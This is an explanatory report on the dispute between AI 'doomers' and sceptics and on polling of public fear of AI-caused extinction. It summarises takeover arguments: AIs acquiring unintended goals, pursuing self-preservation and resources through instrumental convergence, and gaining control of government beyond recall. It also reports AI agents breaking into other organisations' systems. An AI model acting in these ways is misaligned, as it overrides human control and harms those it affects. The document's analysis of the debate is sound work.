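# AI doomers and sceptics: public understanding of AI risk and the dispute over intelligence and the singularity

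## What do doomers and sceptics disagree about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as answering questions, making plans, proving theorems and writing software. The AI systems most people now use are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text. Developers usually train them further to hold conversations and carry out tasks. Some researchers and writers expect machines to surpass human beings before long, and see a substantial chance that the machines will then kill everyone or take control permanently. Critics call these people "doomers". Different sceptics reject different parts of the doomers' case, and often accept the rest.

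The dispute reached governments in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One signatory was Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had quit Google that month over his fears. Within two weeks the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the alarm of "scientists and experts". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he overlooked deep divisions among those experts, who disagree about whether advanced AI would be good for us and whether it will transform society at all.

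In September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined but defended his view that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous". Alexander answered him point by point in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), and Pinker replied in November with the much longer *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (2026), Robbins observes that both men think AI is dangerous, want it regulated and oppose a ban, so they disagree only about the nature of the machine.

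### The terms

In this dispute, intelligence means success at reaching goals across many settings and implies nothing about feelings. The New Savanna blog post *Just what is intelligence anyhow* (2022) quotes a definition from an earlier debate between Pinker and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson: "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". Both sides can accept this definition, but they disagree about whether the ability is a single thing that a machine might have far more of than we do.

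Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Writers set the threshold differently, which affects the dates they forecast. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), sets it at the ability to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives a 50% chance of reaching it by 2034. Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Alignment means making a system pursue what its developers or users intend.

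An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects, and p(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI will cause such an outcome. Pinker, as Robbins reports, dismisses these estimates as "moods with decimal points". The number also means little without a definition of doom. Alexander gives his as 20%, which is his chance that the first AIs too powerful to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they do not, he sees a 30% chance that something else, such as a permanent dictatorship, curtails human potential forever. Counting both outcomes gives 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), more than double the figure he is known for.

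### Where the singularity came from

The singularity is the point at which self-accelerating technological progress becomes too fast for people to foresee what follows. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that was better than every human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

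*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a hostile history of such ideas, traces them from Good to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In a 1993 paper for NASA, Vinge combined Good's intelligence explosion with the general acceleration of technology and the desire for competitive advantage. He thought so much would be at stake that people would do anything to be first.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the most confident case for the idea. He argues that each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-curve, but a steeper successor takes over each time, so the overall trend stays exponential. He expects the singularity in the mid-2040s and looks forward to it as a fusion of human and machine intelligence.

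The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the same prospect into a warning. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) sets aside the historical curves of Vinge and Kurzweil and takes its predicted dates from surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini suspect that the experts' answers still reflected those curves, because about 68% of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters ran. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's dates, but it doesn't address his account of how a superintelligent agent might behave.

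### The case for catastrophe

The argument has many versions. Most of them share six steps:

1. Machines can match human intelligence.
2. They will do so soon.
3. They will then go far beyond it.
4. They may pursue goals that we did not intend.
5. We may fail to stop them.
6. This danger therefore deserves priority.

The first step starts from the fact that thinking minds exist. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptic's talk, lists this among Bostrom's premises as "Proof of Concept". For "soon", doomers rely on trends. Alexander points to the exponential growth in the length of task that AI can complete. For "far beyond", he supplements Good's loop with the record of chess and Go, where programs took only a few years to go from beating some professionals to beating everyone.

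Alexander argues that training could easily give an AI unintended goals, without any malice, because values like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Many doomers add instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would share subgoals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The fifth step concerns what Alexander calls the point of no return, after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to get rid of them. By then the AI might be able to kill everyone at once, or might already control too much of the government and the economy.

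Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that many people in AI now believe that AI will soon automate AI research, that the resulting feedback will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. None of these claims is about danger, and an optimist can accept all three. Williams also points out that each claim combines a direction with a speed, so someone can accept where AI is going but doubt how fast it will get there.

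### Where the sceptics get off

The philosopher John Searle rejects the first of the argument's six steps. Fisher and Severini class him as a strong sceptic, for whom intelligence arises only from biological evolution and "artificial intelligence" is a misnomer. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is often grouped with him, and Grba cites Seth against the idea that minds are information processors which could run on any material. But Seth mainly doubts whether computation is enough for consciousness, and none of the six steps involves consciousness. His doubt affects the argument only if intelligence requires consciousness, because otherwise a machine that felt nothing could still plan better than we do.

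Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, expects machines to surpass us eventually but denies that language models will do so. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed that machines first learn an internal model of how the world behaves, largely by observing it. Sempere (2023) also questions the timing. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, he accepts the chain of reasoning "in the limit" but doubts that it justifies specific fears about the near future, since dangers may first appear in limited and milder forms.

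Pinker accepts that machines can be intelligent but objects to the leap from there to superintelligence. In an essay that Aaronson published in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* in July 2022, Pinker compares "superintelligence" to "superpower": anyone can imagine Superman, but nobody will create him by scaling up steroids. He argues that every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment reveal. Aaronson replied that the birth canal and the body's energy supply limited the human brain, so there is no reason to think it is anywhere near the physical maximum. Alexander argues more simply that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that at some point the series will surpass humans.

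Alexander's reply seems enough to justify the word "superintelligence". It answers Pinker's point about knowledge less well, because even a brilliant machine would have to wait for its experiments to finish.

Pinker also denies that intelligence brings a will to dominate. A commenter in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, an Alignment Forum discussion, quotes him mocking the idea that a tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". The commenter objects that doomers argue from instrumental convergence, which doesn't require an AI to want domination for its own sake.

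Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that society will change as fast as the technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through the economy, and they expect people to keep control in the meantime. Alexander grants much of this. His median guesses are that, once AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, it will take ten years before AI actually does half of them, but only four before it outshines the top geniuses in 90% of fields. On these estimates, superhuman AI would arrive while offices were still adopting less capable systems. The dispute depends on whether an AI could become dangerous inside a laboratory or would first need wide deployment, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slow.

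Others dispute that existential risk from AI should take priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on the subject and found bold, often unsupported claims and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or corporate power. They would shift attention to how society uses AI now. Their finding undermines the academic literature, but they acknowledge that most of this debate happens in blogs and books. Weak papers also do not show that the danger is small.

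Someone can also accept that every step is possible and still end with low odds, because the probabilities multiply. Giving each of the first five steps a 70% chance, supposing the earlier ones true, yields about 17%. At 50% each, the result is about 3%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used this method with his own premises in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and got roughly 5% by 2070, which he later raised to above 10%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, distrusts the method because splitting any argument into enough stages and giving each a modest probability will always make the product look small.

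| Sceptic | Step denied | The doubt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Searle | 1: machines can match us | Intelligence arises only from biology | Fisher and Severini, describing him |
| Anil Seth | None directly; 1 if intelligence needs consciousness | Computation may not suffice for consciousness | Grba, citing him |
| Yann LeCun | 2: soon | Language models are the wrong route | LeCun's 2022 paper |
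| Sempere | 2: soon | The reasoning holds only in the long run | Sempere |
| Steven Pinker | 3: far beyond us; 4: unintended goals | Intelligence is not a limitless power and brings no will to dominate | Aaronson; *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | 5: failure to stop them | Slow adoption leaves people in control | *AI as Normal Technology* |
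| Bareis and colleagues | 6: priority | Speculation draws attention from present harms | Bareis and colleagues |
| Joe Carlsmith | None | Each step is uncertain, so the total is low | Carlsmith's 2021 report |

### Doomers, and who calls them that

Doomers also disagree among themselves. An explainer called *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes those who think extinction plausible enough to justify sacrifices from those who think it highly probable. Yudkowsky and others at his Machine Intelligence Research Institute hold the stronger view. Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement, which commits its signatories only to the weaker one. Hinton has attributed the gap between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". Bengio has moved into policy work, and in 2024 became chair of one of the groups drafting the European Union's code of practice for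 general-purpose AI. Alexander is more hopeful about alignment than most people in AI safety, partly because language models have turned out "surprisingly friendly". He still supports campaigns for a pause in AI development, though nervously.

Few doomers chose the name. TechTarget found that people use "doomer" more often as an insult than to describe themselves, and Alexander once wrote a post on why he was not as much of a doomer as some. Qureshi, summarising an interview about the culture of Silicon Valley, describes it as the valley's lowest-status label. The word is also used in Washington. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* (Lovely, 2025) quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". *Some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the best case against the word. The label turns a belief that someone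 holds on the evidence into an identity, and people find it hard to think clearly about their identities. It also groups people who see a 10% chance of doom with those who see a 95% chance.

### Is the split philosophical?

Fisher and Severini think that technical knowledge will not settle much of this disagreement. They divide the field into "transformationalists", who believe that AGI is coming and will remake society, and sceptics, who doubt it. This division is unusual because it groups Kurzweil, an enthusiast, with Bostrom, a worrier, as transformationalists. Strong transformationalists consider the change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Strong sceptics reject long-range forecasting, while weak ones accept it but use different curves.

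Fisher and Severini find three questions behind these positions: whether a non-biological intelligence can exist and whether we could recognise it, how far ahead anyone can sensibly forecast and from how much history, and whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back. If innovations outpace the bottlenecks, the result is a singularity. If they only keep pace, growth is steady, and if they fall behind, progress stagnates. Fisher and Severini hold that none of the answers can be scientifically proven, and that transformationalists bear the heaviest burden because they need a favourable answer to all three.

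They are persuasive about the first question, at least where it concerns "genuine" intelligence rather than performance. They go too far on the other two, as one of their own examples shows. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a forecaster and long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. In the United States it is now near 92%. Modis had a philosophy of history, but he also made a forecast, and it was wrong. Alexander's figure of 90% of knowledge-work jobs can be checked in the same way.

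The sceptics' warning about belief in AGI is harder to dismiss. If enough governments and companies become convinced that AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it, as Vinge foresaw, and the race may make it inevitable. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* similarly argues that doomers helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI by persuading people that superintelligence was achievable and supremely powerful.

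## What does the public believe about the dangers of AI, and what changes its mind?

Most Americans tell pollsters they are concerned about AI threatening human survival. Far fewer think extinction is likely, and very few count AI among the political issues that matter most to them. A large part of the public therefore shares the doomers' fear but does not treat it as a priority, and the size of that group depends a great deal on exactly what pollsters ask.

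### The main polls

Quinnipiac University Poll asked Americans the most direct recent question, about human survival, in its September survey *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two other pollsters asked about the pace of AI that month. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports the results from AP-NORC, a joint centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, and CBS News published its own in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

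Earlier in the year, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported a magazine poll that covered both likelihood and priority. Android Central reported on a 2025 survey that the polling company YouGov ran for Yahoo. Two YouGov polls from 2023 provide a baseline, and the November poll (YouGov, 2023) asked the same question as the April one.

| Pollster | Date | US sample | Question | Result |
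|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | April 2023 | 20,810 adults | How concerned "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat |
| YouGov | November 2023 | 1,989 adults | The same | 43% very or somewhat |
| Yahoo/YouGov, in Android Central | 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | Whether AI will surpass people, and whether it may one day destroy humanity | Most expected the first and feared the second |
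| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether extinction because of AI is likely; which two issues matter most | 27% likely; 6% named AI |
| CBS News | 16–18 September 2026 | 2,051 adults | Whether US companies should stop, slow, maintain or speed up AI development | 55% stop or slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 adults | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 73% very or somewhat |
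| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, not fast enough or about right | 64% too fast |

Much of the difference between the 46% in the first row and the 73% in the sixth, three years later, is probably due to wording. Quinnipiac's question, about whether AI "could potentially threaten" survival, is much easier to say yes to than YouGov's, about AI that "will cause the end of the human race". On wording close to YouGov's, concern at first fell. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* gives 36% for a survey of 1,110 adults in late 2024. YouGov found concern rising again by June 2025. In February and March 2026, 41% were concerned when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, which could mean AI or anything else. Some of the 73% may reflect the alarms of that September.

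Poll results also depend on how respondents are recruited. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and leaves out every poll that used an opt-in panel, which anyone can join. Roser cites one opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, whereas Pew Research Center found 3% when it put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov's 2023 polling used an opt-in panel, weighted to match the population. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC drew random samples, so their percentages deserve more trust, while YouGov's figures are most useful for comparing one year with another.

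Quinnipiac also made people choose between two dangers. More of them were worried about humans using AI to harm humanity (52%) than about autonomous AI agents doing the harm (33%). Only the second fear is distinctive of doomers, since someone can worry about a terrorist with a chatbot without accepting any of the six steps in the argument for catastrophe. Still, a forced choice hides people who fear both. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, which is consistent with Quinnipiac's result if many people fear both dangers but think humans are more likely to cause harm.

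### Why 73%, 27% and 6% do not conflict

Three of these figures look as though they describe three different countries. They come from questions that set very different tests.

| Key word | Share | What a person must think to be in that share |
|---|---|---|
| "Concerned" | 73% | AI might threaten human survival, and that is troubling |
| "Likely" | 27% | Extinction because of AI is a likely outcome |
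| "Top issue" | 6% | AI matters more than every other issue except perhaps one |

A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 5% has good reason to be very concerned, since everyone she knows would die, but she would not call it likely. Asked for her top two issues, she might choose prices and health care, which affect her this month. She would count towards the 73% and towards neither of the other figures, without contradicting herself. Rethink Priorities, a research group that polled 2,444 US adults in April 2023, points out that "concerned" can mean at least three things: that the person thinks the outcome is probable, that they think it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it.

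It is harder to explain why most voters who do think extinction likely don't make AI a priority. In The Argument's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but more than nine in ten of them (25% of the sample) left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2% of the sample both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, so most of the 6% who ranked AI that highly did not think it likely to kill everyone. They presumably had jobs or something else in mind.

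The claim in The Argument's title that such voters "don't care" goes too far. A question about top issues forces people to rank their concerns, and they may leave out a danger because no politician seems able to do anything about it. Answers also depend on the time frame. Rethink Priorities found that only 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, but 22% thought so for fifty years. When YouGov set no time limit that same month, 44% called it at least somewhat likely, and some of them may have been thinking of a time generations away.

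There is also evidence that the belief is often shallow. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, and 72% said little or not at all. Worry was more strongly associated with expecting AI to do more harm than good than with expecting it to cause extinction. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. YouGov found a similar ranking among nine threats, with AI fifth, well behind nuclear weapons and world war at 66% each.

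Merely naming a threat can create concern about it. In April 2023, 43% of YouGov's respondents were concerned about the end of the human race from any cause, but 46% were concerned about AI ending it, even though the first possibility includes the second. The gap was small for AI but much larger for nuclear weapons. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which a specific story seems more probable than the general category it belongs to.

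Headlines can also blur the difference between seeing a moderate risk and fearing the end of humanity. On 16 September 2026, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) described about two-thirds of respondents as warning of a moderate risk. Common Dreams covered what was probably the same poll under the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

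Answers to policy questions are just as sensitive to wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the wording of five polls in which between 55% and 77% wanted AI to slow down or thought it too fast. The lowest and highest figures came from CBS News and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart. CBS News offered a choice between stopping, slowing, keeping the pace and speeding up, and 12% chose to stop. Quinnipiac's first two options were to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", and 30% chose to stop. Unsurprisingly, more people accepted a temporary stop with a stated reason than an open-ended one. Quinnipiac did not ask about a permanent halt, so its 77% does not measure support for one.

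### Is it the same elsewhere?

International surveys mostly measure something vaguer than fear of extinction. Ipsos surveyed 32 countries for *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) and found that AI made almost equal numbers of people "excited" and "nervous". Each respondent could report both feelings, and many did. Adults under 35 were both the most nervous group (52%) and the most excited (56%), according to Ipsos' *Understanding Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026).

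In Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62% of Britons said that products and services using AI made them nervous, compared with 50% across the 32 countries surveyed, and only 29% said they were excited by them. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* reports that most Americans call AI's present effect on society mixed, but 35% call it negative and 10% positive.

Pew Research Center asked people in many countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were more concerned than excited, compared with only 16% in South Korea. No more than three in ten people in any country were mainly excited, so South Koreans are better described as undecided than as enthusiastic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in South-East Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and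 the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tend to fear the future more, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". This is less of a paradox than it sounds, because rich countries differ from poor ones in many ways besides their use of chatbots, including how much people feel they have to lose. A comparison of countries also cannot show whether the people who use AI within a country are the ones who worry.

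### What do people think AI is?

Most people find it plausible that machines will become more intelligent than humans. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 67% of US adults thought this at least moderately likely to happen eventually. YouGov (2024) found that 44% thought it likely, and that some believed it had already happened. YouGov also found that the share who consider computers smarter than people doubled between 2022 and early 2026. Any disagreement between the public and the doomers is not mainly about whether machines can be intelligent.

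Beliefs about machine consciousness are less settled, and again they depend on the question. In a 2024 study, the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate, on a 100-point scale, how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. Two-thirds rated it above the minimum, so they didn't rule the possibility out, and frequent users gave higher ratings. But when the Sentience Institute, which studies attitudes to digital minds, asked Americans in 2023 whether any existing AI was sentient, only about one in five said yes.

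The public also worries little about the suffering of AI systems. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, a group that publishes psychological research and tools, asked 403 Americans about 16 possible problems with AI, and this one came last by a clear margin. Clearer Thinking suggests that many people find AI consciousness implausible or exclude AI from moral concern. Three-quarters of Americans also think AI is incapable of making ethical decisions, according to *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026).

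None of this shows that people fear AI because they imagine it as a resentful mind. The argument for catastrophe doesn't require AI to be conscious, and a person might fear a powerful machine because it feels nothing. But the image that a survey question brings to mind seems to affect the answers. Early in 2023, Monmouth University described AI to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9% expected it to do more good than harm. A few months later, Rethink Priorities left out the description and offered more gradations of answer, and 48% expected more good than harm. The two polls also sampled people differently, so the description can't be assumed to explain the whole gap, but Rethink Priorities suspects that it made respondents think of hostile machines.

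Some of these images come from stories about robots. When Stephen Cave and colleagues at Cambridge surveyed the British public for *Scary Robots* (2019), 42% could give a plausible definition of AI and 25% thought it meant robots. Of the eight common stories about AI in the survey, respondents were most familiar with the one about automation, followed by the one about AI becoming more powerful than humans. The survey predates ChatGPT, and hundreds of millions of people have since formed an impression of AI by using it. No good study seems to have measured how much of today's fear comes from films, how much from the news and how much from experience.

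Pollsters assume that the public has only a hazy understanding of AI. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at Pew, told 80,000 Hours that her team avoids technical terms and often offers "not sure" as an answer. On some questions, about a fifth of people choose it. A poll without this option will record some of them as believers or doubters.

### Does knowing or using AI calm people down?

People who use AI or say they know a lot about it are more likely to fear that it will cause human extinction, which suggests that this fear doesn't come from unfamiliarity. In YouGov's 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In the late-2024 survey that MarketingProfs described, concern was 36% overall but 49% among people who claimed to know a great deal about AI.

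Age may explain some of this. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned, against 30% of those over 65, and young people also tend to use new technology more. People who say they know a lot about AI may also have read more about its dangers, or may be more inclined to follow such arguments. Working in technology makes hardly any difference. In YouGov's poll of early 2026, 43% of people who had ever worked in the industry were concerned about a technology ending humanity, against 41% of everyone polled.

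The pattern reverses for AI's ordinary effects. YouGov (2026) found in March that Americans who had never used AI were the most pessimistic about its effects on society. Among those who had seen it used but had not tried it, 62% expected mostly or entirely negative effects, compared with 47% of all adults. The pessimism may come first, since people who dislike AI have a reason not to use it. The survey therefore doesn't show that using AI would make them less pessimistic.

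Familiarity with AI and goodwill towards it have not risen together. Gallup (2026), in its annual survey with Bentley University, found that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, while the share of people who said they knew about AI rose from 64% to 70%. Pew found that experts were much more hopeful about AI than the public, but they know AI in a different way from someone who uses it to draft emails, and many of them earn a living from it.

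People can find AI useful and still think it might end badly. In 2023, heavy users were more likely than non-users to hold both views. Ignorance alone does not explain the public's fear of AI, but learning about AI does not make everyone afraid either.

### What moved opinion before 2026

American opinion on AI shifted most when ChatGPT was released. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was still 52% in June 2026. Among people over 30, nearly all of the rise happened in those first two years, while concern among younger adults has kept climbing. Ipsos describes the same pattern internationally, with a sudden shift between its 2022 and 2023 surveys and little change since.

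But 2023 also brought the first major round of warnings, including the extinction statement that Hinton and Bengio signed. YouGov (2023) had long asked people in Britain to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% picked robots or AI in 2016, and the figure changed little for years before jumping ten points in 2023. A striking new product and alarming headlines had arrived within months of each other, so these surveys can't separate their effects. Pew's figures show no comparable jump over the following three years, even though AI improved enormously, which suggests that better technology alone does not keep raising concern.

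### The warnings of September 2026

A second round of warnings is a better test, because pollsters were by then asking about AI constantly. In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned from the AI company Anthropic. In a post on X he accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes his claim that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

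This resignation differed from earlier ones because Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote, putting the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Two days later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

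None of this was new to people in the field. Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, thought the biggest surprise was how few people had already known that AI's builders held such views. September 2026 is therefore something like a natural experiment, because tens of millions of people learned at about the same time that insiders were frightened. If expert alarm changes public opinion, answers to the same pollsters' questions should change too.

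| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, late September 2026 |
| AI is advancing too fast (Economist/YouGov) | 71%, May 2026 | 71%, October 2026 |
| The same, Democrats | 77% | 82% |
| The same, Republicans | 68% | 59% |
| Concerned about AI ending the human race, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, mid-September 2026 |
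| The same, conservatives | 45% | 44% |

The two-point fall in the first row is too small to mean much in samples of this size. But the question is about daily life, and someone may think AI is helpful at work now and will be dangerous in a decade. The figures in the second row are identical but not directly comparable. The answers that YouGov (2026) reported in May add up to 100% without any "don't know", whereas 7% chose that answer in October. Leaving them out would raise the October figure to about 76%. The October sample also consisted of registered voters. There may therefore have been a small rise despite the identical figures, but not a large one.

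Democrats and Republicans, however, moved apart. The gap between them on whether AI was advancing too fast grew from nine points to 23 by October. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows liberals and conservatives also dividing over extinction, which had concerned them about equally in 2023. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), conducted from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. Less than a year earlier, Clearer Thinking had found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, although its sample was small.

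The warnings reached both parties, so they don't explain the partisan split on their own. A likelier cause is that politicians took sides. President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown within days, citing competition with China, and Hendrix notes reporting that Democrats were attacking his resistance to regulation in the midterm campaign. Part of the split is older, since YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives covers three years, and Democrats were already slightly more concerned than Republicans in Pew's June survey. Other events that summer also make the cause harder to identify. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems, and Anthropic's chief executive had himself called for a slower pace.

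The warnings may have deepened people's concern more than they spread it. Someone who was "somewhat concerned" in May and "very concerned" in October would not change a total that combines the two. Judging by these figures, Coxon and Hubinger probably got many people talking about extinction but changed fewer minds than the number of views suggests. The Argument's pollsters had said in June that they expected opinion to move quickly once people saw the harm in their own lives, and one of them feared that it would take a crisis.

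### Can an argument change people's minds?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a study at Harvard that surveyed the same people before and after they heard the case for doom at a book talk on 11 March 2026. The study comes closer to showing who heard what than polls taken before and after a news event. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as the possibility that language models understand human values better than earlier designs would have. The audience then asked questions.

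About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band before the talk to the 60–80% band afterwards, but a median can jump a whole band when only a few people change their answers. The average rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

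The effect depended on how much people already knew. Among the 15 who had heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates, none lowered them, and the average rose by 12 points. Their confidence in their answers also rose more than any other group's. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, but two people are too few to support any theory about experts. The pattern among newcomers is more solid and suggests that the argument has most of its effect the first time someone hears it.

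The study's obvious weakness is that people who spend an evening on a book with that title are not typical. Of those who came, 93% already agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. When pollsters put the same statement to American voters in 2023, 70% agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024 about 40% did. The study also had no control group. The second survey came straight after the talk, when people may have felt some pressure to say they had been persuaded, and the researchers did not ask them again a month later. One of the two researchers was also the person trying to persuade the audience. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their result is believable as a measure of how a sympathetic audience responds on the night, but it is weak evidence of how the same talk would affect the 72% who told Rethink Priorities that they hardly worried.

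Random assignment solves several of these problems. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at Zurich, used it in experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms. The experiments provide much better evidence than the Harvard study did that doomer messages influence ordinary people, at least for the length of a questionnaire.

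Sceptical messages have had less testing. The closest test is an experiment in YouGov's second poll of April 2023, which randomly gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. With no arguments on either side, 57% supported a pause. Support was 61% when the question mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for one in a letter citing "profound risks". It was 60% when the question also included the critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits.

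The poll detected no effect from the sceptics' case, but each version went to only about 330 people, too few to reliably detect a difference of less than about seven points. The sceptics' case was also a single sentence from unnamed critics, placed after a warning from more than a thousand named industry leaders. It contained none of the sceptics' actual reasons, such as Pinker's doubt that intelligence is a limitless power or Narayanan and Kapoor's view that slow adoption leaves people in control.

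## What do AI researchers and forecasters expect?

Researchers who publish on AI typically put the chance that it will cause human extinction or a similarly bad outcome at 5% or 10%. People who work on AI safety often give much higher figures, while forecasters with strong records in geopolitics give much lower ones. Most researchers still expect AI to do more good than harm. Their estimates of when machines will match humans are spread over decades, partly because they disagree and partly because small changes to a question change the answers a lot.

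### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round, the largest, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 answered.

One question was about the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16%, because a minority gave very high figures.

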